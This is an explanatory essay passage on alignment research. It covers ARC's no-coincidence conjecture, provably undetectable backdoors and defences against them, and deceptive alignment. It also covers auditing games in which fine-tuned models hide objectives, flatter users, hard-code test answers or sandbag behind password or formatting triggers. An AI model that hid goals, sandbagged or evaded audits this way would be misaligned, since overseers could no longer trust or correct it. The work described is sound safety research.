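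Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a good example of heuristic explanation. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If being prime were independent for *n* and *n* + 2, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. But a large prime *n* must be odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about one in 95. *n* also isn't divisible by 3, which makes *n* + 2 more likely to be divisible by 3 and lowers the estimate to one in 127. Further corrections settle at about one in 145, which agrees well with the actual counts, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. A heuristic explanation of a network would be a list of such connections, possibly a very long one.

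Mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress. A new lamp in the vault would also change why the video looks the way it does, so a detector could raise many false alarms. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the idea was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has instead focused on whether such explanations exist.

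### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise claim about reversible circuits. The gates in these circuits never give the same output for two different inputs, so anyone can work back from a circuit's output to its input.

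Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm *V*, which runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

1. For every *C* with the property *P*, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of *C* for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
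2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

The property would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect roughly 1,000 of them to produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance of none doing so is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice π could consist of this fact.

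The conjecture is about the same kind of fact that a developer wants to know about a model, namely that no input of a certain sort leads to a certain sort of output. When *n* is 100, random tests can't establish this, because even a circuit that behaves randomly would almost never fail one. (ARC rejected a simpler version of the conjecture partly because an algorithm could satisfy it by trying a few random inputs.)

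*V* can accept some circuits that lack the property, provided that it accepts few random ones. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim of the form "no input does this" has a short proof. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false. Many also expect the weaker, 99% conjecture to be false, and the Alignment Research Center has said that it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted.

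Other researchers have started to work on the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that, given one plausible extra assumption, a weak version implies versions as strong as we like. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose moving it from circuits to neural networks. For this, a random network's outputs on different inputs have to be nearly independent, or a pattern in them wouldn't be much of a coincidence. They show that wide random networks with suitable settings have this feature exactly when the activation function σ, the function that each unit applies to its total input, is nonlinear and satisfies

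$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0$$

The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a mean of about 0.4 and so fails. Subtracting that mean fixes it.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists, and a developer would still have to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has therefore also proposed a version in which every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that takes about as long and builds the explanation while the network trains. ARC would consider doubling the cost of training minor compared with avoiding a catastrophe. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm would need to use it. ARC requires the explanation to help with randomly chosen questions so that it can't simply contain the answer to one question.

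### How much has anyone explained?

So far, full explanations exist only for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For a list of two numbers, the trained model has ten parameters and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. By studying it, the researchers were able to write down a perfect version by hand. It keeps two running values, *a* and *b*. It starts them at zero, and for each number *x* it replaces them with

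$$a'=\max(0,\,b-a+x), \qquad b'=\max(0,\,a-b-x)$$

After both numbers, it picks the first position if *a* is larger than *b* and the second if *b* is larger. For the list (3, 5), the values go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, 0), so it correctly picks the first position.

To decide whether they fully understood the trained model, the researchers counted what their explanation left surprising, at one bit for each yes-or-no fact they had to check. They needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that were equal to within one part in 2,048. The total, 40 bits, is plausibly about as much selection as training needed to find the model. An explanation that needed far more bits would mostly be a list of facts about the model.

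The researchers think they also more or less understand a 32-parameter model that handles lists of three. They do not yet understand a 432-parameter model that handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 internal units track recognisable quantities, such as the largest number so far, but most of the other 11 depend on each other in ways that nobody has worked out. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough just to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as testing can.

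The 2026 results on random networks are the best progress so far. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the first half of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing half would update the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights. The center wants to do this during training partly because cryptography suggests that things learned in training can be hidden in the finished weights.

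In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), who was a researcher at ARC until January of that year, doubted that ARC's plan could work. A network learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the only explanation for this pattern is that people write it. But if an explanation can accept some regularities as brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model could then go undetected. Matolcsi didn't see how anyone would decide which regularities an explanation can accept.

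A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its position had changed. An explanation could now take brute facts only from the outside world, and it would have to account for everything the network does with them. It would also have to use simple facts where possible. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little of a network, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. That seems a good answer in principle, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on networks trained on real data.

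In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Might networks share our concepts?

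Much of this work would be unnecessary if trained networks used roughly the same concepts as people. They might, since they learn from human writing and pictures of the human world, and "diamond" is a useful concept for predicting what happens in a vault. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a strong version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many different kinds of mind would settle on similar concepts. The gender features in Marks's classifier are consistent with this idea.

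If this is true, it removes the breaker's best reply to the complexity penalty. The dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours would stay short no matter how large the predictor became, and the direct translator would be simpler than a whole model of a person.

Christiano and colleagues accept that networks may turn out like this. In 2021, they saw some structures inside language models that people could recognise and a lot that people couldn't. They worried more about a messy predictor whose internal quantities didn't match any concept, high-level or low-level, than about one that neatly modelled the world in terms of atoms. They also thought networks might become harder to understand as their abilities surpassed people's. A method that relies on shared concepts could then work well for years and fail on the first systems that model things we don't understand.

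Even if the concepts match, an honest report could still be hard to get, because a predictor trained on human behaviour would probably also have the human concept of "what a person would believe". It could have one clear feature for the diamond being on the pedestal and another for people thinking that it is, and a reporter trained on easy cases could learn to read either. The developer would then face much the same problem as Marks with his professors and nurses, and could test the two features on a robbery staged to fool everyone except the person who planned it.

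## Can weights conceal behaviour from someone who reads them?

Nobody set out to make the vault's predictor hard to read. But if an outside company had trained it and wanted to keep secret control over it, the company could have chosen the weights to get past the developer's inspection. Computer scientists study this problem in terms of backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger but behave normally on nearly everything else.

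*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lender that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The lender can check the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company might hold a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

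### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two trainers. An honest trainer runs an agreed procedure and delivers a model *h*. A dishonest trainer runs a different procedure, which produces a model *h̃* and a key. An observer *A* receives one of these models and outputs 1 if it seems to have a backdoor. The observer's advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|$$

The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every observer whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability assumes observers can only query the model, while white-box undetectability assumes they also have every weight.

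Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can take the output of any training procedure and add a backdoor that black-box observers can't detect. An observer who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs the same assumption. Somebody who reads the weights may well see that the trainer has added something, since the construction isn't designed to hide it, but they still can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

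The white-box results cover far fewer models. In one, the network has a single hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The other result covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern planted in random data. In both, the backdoor is undetectable even if the observer has the training data and the random numbers used in training, as well as the weights. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

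The 2022 paper also shows that any network can be rewritten as a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every possible loss, so gradient descent never changes it. However, a developer would notice this when they first tried to fine-tune the model, and could refuse it.

### Deep networks and unlimited observers

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends earlier results on undetectable backdoors to networks with more than one hidden layer and to observers with unlimited computing power. Its theorem requires three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers together must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such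 as pixel values.

Under these conditions, a dishonest trainer can produce models whose weights follow almost the same probability distribution as an honest trainer's. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is 0.1, an observer who receives either kind of model with equal probability can guess which kind it is correctly at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computation. When the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

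This backdoor lets the trainer change any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of distant inputs that the model treats as even nearly so similar. Honestly trained models contain such pairs too, so an observer with unlimited time could find one and still not know whether the trainer was honest. The dishonest trainer's secret is knowing where a pair is. The model doesn't compute that secret, so an interpretability researcher would have nothing to find.

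Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on a small network that recognises clothing, but left the exact total variation distance for such a network to future work. They also describe a 2024 result that extends white-box backdoors to some language models, but that method is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. None of these theorems shows that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model trained in the usual way.

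### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The lender may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether its model has one. One defence in the 2022 paper adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This works if the correct answers change smoothly with the input and the backdoor needs only small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes.

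*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general approach and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and return the last two digits, but somebody has corrupted its answer for 13. We can pick a random number from 0 to 99, say 50, and run the program on 50 and 63, which add up to 13 if we keep only the last two digits. The program returns 50 and 41, which add up to 91, the correct answer for 13.

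Each question is random when taken alone, so we run into the corrupted input only 2% of the time. If we repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely. We never learn which input is corrupted, or whether one is.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, and to some classes of yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. For a linear function of *n* variables, the number of queries their basic method needs doesn't grow with *n*, while learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of *n* examples. However, the method can magnify small errors in the model by a factor of about *n*. A second method reduces this factor to about *n*^(9/10) if the noise in the correct answers isn't adversarial.

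These methods use only queries, and the user can check everything they assume about the model by measuring its average accuracy. But they assume a lot about the correct answers. If those answers have no structure to exploit, cleaning up a model through queries is about as hard as training a new one. Whether a request's code is secure is nothing like a linear function of the request, so the methods offer little help with the coding model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the weights could make the general case easier.

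### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the weights and an easier task. The defender doesn't have to certify the whole model, but only to judge, when a particular input arrives, whether that input is the trigger. They define the task as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and an original function *f* from the class.
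2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class.
4. The defender receives either *f* and a fresh random input, or *f\** and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on samples from *D*.

The attacker's choice must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

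so the two functions disagree on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.

Suppose a coding model has 100 customers who send equally many requests, and the function is 1 for a customer whose code leaves out a certain check. Suppose first that every function in the class is 1 for at most one customer, and that ε is 2%. If the attacker starts with a function that is 0 for everybody and customer 40 is randomly chosen as the trigger, the backdoored function is 1 for customer 40 alone. A defender who flags every 1 always wins against this attacker. The attacker can do slightly better by starting with a function that is 1 for customer 7. The defender then gives a false alarm if customer 7 turns up with the original function, and misses the backdoor if customer 7 is the trigger. Each error has a 1% chance in its half of the games, so the defender still wins 99% of the time.

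Now suppose some customers need the check and others don't, in no particular pattern, so the class contains every possible list of 100 zeros and ones. The attacker chooses the original list by tossing coins and then flips the entry for customer 40. The defender sees a list of random bits and the number 40, and can do no better than guess.

The trigger also has to be chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. Otherwise, in the easy class, an attacker who knew that customer 40 was the trigger could choose an original function that returns 1 only for customer 40 and a backdoored function that returns 1 only for some other random customer. With either function, the defender would nearly always see a function that singles out one customer and a request from a different one.

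The two classes differ in their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the easy class it is 1, because no function there can be 1 for two customers. For the class of all lists it is 100. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is *d* and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best chance of winning that the defender can guarantee is at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most

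$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

With *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, this is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε rises to about one in a thousand, the attacker can reduce the defender to guessing.

To achieve the lower bound, the defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, uses the labelled sample to predict the answer on the current input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it has at least a four-in-five chance of missing every input on which the original and backdoored functions differ. Most predictions are therefore learned from labels that match the original function.

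### When the defender has limited time

That strategy can take exponential time. It becomes fast if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that an algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, in polynomial time, nearly always produce a good approximation. So we can efficiently defend any class that we can efficiently learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that the reverse doesn't hold in general, although their counterexample is artificial.

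Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, and an attacker can hide a change in one if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. The attacker can change the circuit's answer on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the whole circuit and that input.

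A defender with unlimited computing time would win almost every game. If the circuits take a million bits to describe, their VC dimension is at most a million. If each input has 100 bits and all inputs are equally likely, then changing the answer on one input makes ε equal to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the defender loses fewer than one game in 10²². The circuit contains enough evidence to detect the change, but nobody can extract that evidence in a reasonable time.

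For decision trees, defence is much easier than learning. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking *k* different bits receives 2⁻ᵏ of them. If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change fewer than one answer in 10 billion, the defender flags any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits.

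The rule rarely causes a false alarm, because each leaf that deep receives fewer than one input in 100,000, and 1,000 such leaves would receive fewer than 1% of inputs. The rule also catches backdoors. Suppose the trigger takes 16 questions in the original tree and *k* in the backdoored one. The two trees give different answers on every input that matches the trigger on all those questions, and at least 2^−(16+*k*) of all inputs do. To keep that fraction under one in 10 billion, the attacker needs *k* to be at least 18, so the defender flags the trigger. If the trigger takes fewer questions in the original tree, *k* has to be even larger. The defender follows a single path through the tree and wins at least 99% of the time.

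This defence depends on access to the internals, since an outside observer can't see how many questions the tree asked. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples. One obvious extension is to check a formula for gates in rare states, but Thomas Read found an obstacle. He constructed a formula that gives a different answer from a simpler one on just one input, yet on random inputs every gate in it receives each combination of incoming values at least one time in eight. A defender would find no gates in rare states unless they first rewrote the formula in an equivalent form.

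### Does a deceptive model resemble a backdoored one?

The game was meant to help explain deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2024) says that current training methods are good at improving average performance on familiar inputs but don't provide good worst-case guarantees. In the analogy, the original function represents a reliably aligned model, the backdoored function represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents a clue that training is over. Anthropic's sleeper agents research used much the same comparison.

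The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives a reason why the theorem for unlimited defenders might apply. A neural network's VC dimension, *d*, is similar to its number of parameters, and developers train larger networks on more data. If a deceptive model differed from an aligned one on a fraction ε of training inputs much larger than 1/*d*, those inputs would come up often enough for training to remove the differences. A deceptive model that survived training should therefore have a small ε, and an unlimited defender wins when ε is small enough compared with 1/*d*.

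But the defender's strategy probably wouldn't work against a deceptive model. It relies on a random trigger that the retrained models are unlikely to have seen, whereas a deceptive model works out for itself when to misbehave. If ordinary training produced one deceptive model, training several more might produce the same deception in all of them, and voting would not remove it. Christiano and colleagues also considered averaging over functions close to the suspect one, which avoids training from scratch. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this smoothing would transfer well to deceptive models either, since it may favour them if their way of thinking is especially general.

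The negative results don't transfer directly either, because gradient descent doesn't optimise weights to defeat a detector, and it is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated cryptographic function by chance. Unlike the 2026 backdoor, where only the trainer knows the secret, a deceptive model has to recognise its own trigger, so some part of its computation must respond to it. A mechanistic defence might detect that response, even on the first input that causes it.

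The Alignment Research Center still takes the circuit result as a warning, because people can't read most of what is inside trained networks even though nobody deliberately scrambled them. I think the clearest lesson from the theorems is narrower.

Someone who can read all of a model's weights cannot always work out, in a reasonable time, how it will behave. A method that succeeds has to use some information about where the weights came from.

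A developer who trained the model knows a lot about how it was made. In the circuit construction, the attacker's secret key would make the trigger easy to detect, and a complete record of training might help a developer in the same way. The Alignment Research Center suggests a version of the game in which the defender can see everything the attacker computed. A record doesn't help in the 2022 white-box results, because the dishonest trainer picked the random numbers. A developer can prevent that attack by generating those numbers independently, but a company that downloads a finished model can't. Developers who let an AI they didn't fully trust run the training of its successor would be in much the same position as the lender.

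## Do auditors with access to internals find more than auditors without it?

To test whether access to internals helps auditors, researchers can use fine-tuning, rather than cryptography, to give an ordinary language model a hidden objective. They then train the model not to confess and give it to auditors who don't know what to look for.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to conceal its objective, a form of reward hacking, and gave auditors different kinds of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover it, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

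This is some evidence that access helps, but four teams are too few to separate the value of access from the skill of the auditors. A team with both the weights and the training data may also succeed just by searching the data. Each person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

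The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected confessions and rewrote them to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone. They trained the other half on the original confessions as well, as examples of what not to say, which made those models more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

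The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and change that model's system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation). The researchers also tested 12 extra tools, one at a time, running the agent 16 times on each model with each tool and 16 times with chat alone. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another AI judged any of them correct.

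Five of the tools were white-box:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were active in the model.
- The logit lens turned activations from a middle layer into the words the model was leaning towards at that point.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained for the purpose, described activations in plain words.
- Two steering tools added numbers to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

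Most of the black-box tools changed the form of the input. The agent could write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give the model raw text to continue outside a conversation. Each of these three tools also had a version in which a second AI wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. The last black-box tool let the agent read about 50 suspicious conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the model.

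| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

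The three best tools were all black-box, and their advantage came from the helper. Without it, they did no better than chat alone.

White-box tools helped on only one class of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the same weaker training that had learned from conversations, both averaged about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did worse than chat, by 3.5 points where the behaviour came from documents and 3.8 points where it came from conversations.

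The gains and losses nearly cancel, but much of the loss comes from steering towards honesty. These figures imply that the other four tools averaged roughly three points better than chat alone. The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the strongest, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any class.

Differences of a few points are weak evidence. A tool's success rate on one class comes from 224 runs across 14 models. The standard error would be about three points if those runs were independent, and it is probably larger because repeated runs on the same model aren't. The best tool's 22-point advantage is much harder to attribute to chance.

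But that advantage nearly disappears on the hardest models. On models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, the tools averaged 51.3%, and continuing raw text with a helper reached 86.6%. On the more secretive models trained on conversations, the tools averaged 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

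So AuditBench doesn't support the idea that access to internals gives auditors a large advantage. But the comparison wasn't quite even. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others, while the helper could write 100 prompts about whatever the agent suspected. If the coding model leaves out its security check only when a request names the bank, and none of the 50 prompts names it, the activations from those prompts may contain no sign of the fault.

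The best "black-box" tools need more than basic chat access. The agent's basic chat access was similar to what most commercial interfaces offer. But to make a model continue raw text or write the user's message, an auditor has to control the exact input, including the markers that separate speakers. Many outside auditors would have to ask for that control, though it's much less to ask for than the weights.

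### Good evidence, wrong answer

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in eight runs, because the list of features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools with helpers.

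None of these white-box tools helped the agent with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's message, with a helper, raised the agent's success to 15 of 16 runs. In these messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming to work at different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

Often, though, a tool produced useful evidence and the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several causes.

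The agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which reveals nothing. A helper solves this by doing the work for the agent.

A tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

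In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also read summaries that described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, which was the hidden behaviour, and concluded that the model was sycophantic.

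Thinking of the right guess is much harder than checking it, so the low scores for white-box tools show only what one fairly weak agent did with them. A better investigator might do more with the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. They had to filter the white-box outputs heavily before the agent could use them. They tuned those filters on the models with weaker training against confession, which may be one reason the tools did badly on the models with stronger training.

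### Models that underperform on purpose

Human auditors can also have the right evidence and not act on it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test. A developer who trusted such a test might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless its input began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and even there it showed its full ability when the description of its tools was indented with two spaces instead of the usual four.

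The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes changed language while reasoning. Yew, made to look bigger with layers that did nothing, was the small model that Cedar imitated.

A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on their activations. It then had another 80 hours, when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the blue team gave, at the end of each stage, that each model was a sandbagger. To win, the team had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, so it may have exaggerated its confidence.

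| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first stage, the team was right about only one of the five models, Oak, and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because Oak was sandbagging on hacking but the team was more confident that it was sandbagging on reasoning problems, which it wasn't. After fine-tuning, the team was right about two models.

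The red team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for each next token, so it made the sort of mistakes a weaker model makes, and its answers did not expose it. The blue team also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a suspicious improvement, but some of the harmless models improved more than Cedar did.

The probes did better. The blue team trained them on each model's activations after telling the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, more consistently than they did any other model. This was the best evidence the team had, but the team mostly ignored it because they couldn't be sure what the probes were measuring. Double negatives raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, and Oak's final-layer probe failed the team's own checks.

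This result favours access to internals, but the rules of the game also favoured it. The red team could train its models to defeat tests of their answers, but it wasn't allowed to train them against probes. A developer who had never used a probe in training would be in a similar position, but someone trying to deceive auditors could train against probes too.

### What further training can reveal

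In the second stage, the blue team fine-tuned models on one correct solution from a stronger model and measured how much they improved. Cedar's scores on the tasks it had been sandbagging rose by roughly the amount it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to fine-tune Yew, or to try the hacking challenges with any model. Taylor and colleagues tried those challenges afterwards, and Oak improved by 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it.

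Training is still an imperfect way to detect sandbagging, because harmless models can improve too. Baobab, a harmless model, gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. But a developer who wants to know what a model can do can train it before measuring, without deciding whether it was sandbagging, since training on one correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that it might be harder to bring out the full ability of a model that had its own reasons for underperforming.

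An auditor can do this kind of training without access to the model's weights. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed model, through the interface OpenAI sells to customers. They used 770 short examples in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct.

They then gave the model long tasks with a second, secret objective, such as getting the user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep that objective confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had one. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of admissions that were true, with recall *R*, the share of secret objectives that the model admitted:

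$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The original model never admitted anything and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret objective despite being more honest when questioned.

That is a striking result for so little training, but the model could read the secret in its instructions. Even an honest model may not be able to report a habit it acquired in training. Li and colleagues show that an auditor can train a model to stop concealing what it has read, which is an easier problem than the one in AuditBench.

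### Traces of the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) got much better results from internals by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Most had learned a set of false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give dangerous advice or to hide a particular word in a guessing game, and one had learned to express a love of cats.

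The researchers ran 10,000 samples of random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right)$$

*N* is the number of samples, and *h* is the list of activations at position *j* for sample *xᵢ*. Suppose one activation averages 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.9 after. The web text has nothing to do with baking, so the 0.7 change must come from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

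Minder and colleagues translated these activation differences into words. For a model trained on documents about cake, the words were about cooking. When the researchers exaggerated the differences by adding them back into the activations, the model wrote text much like its training documents, even in reply to unrelated requests.

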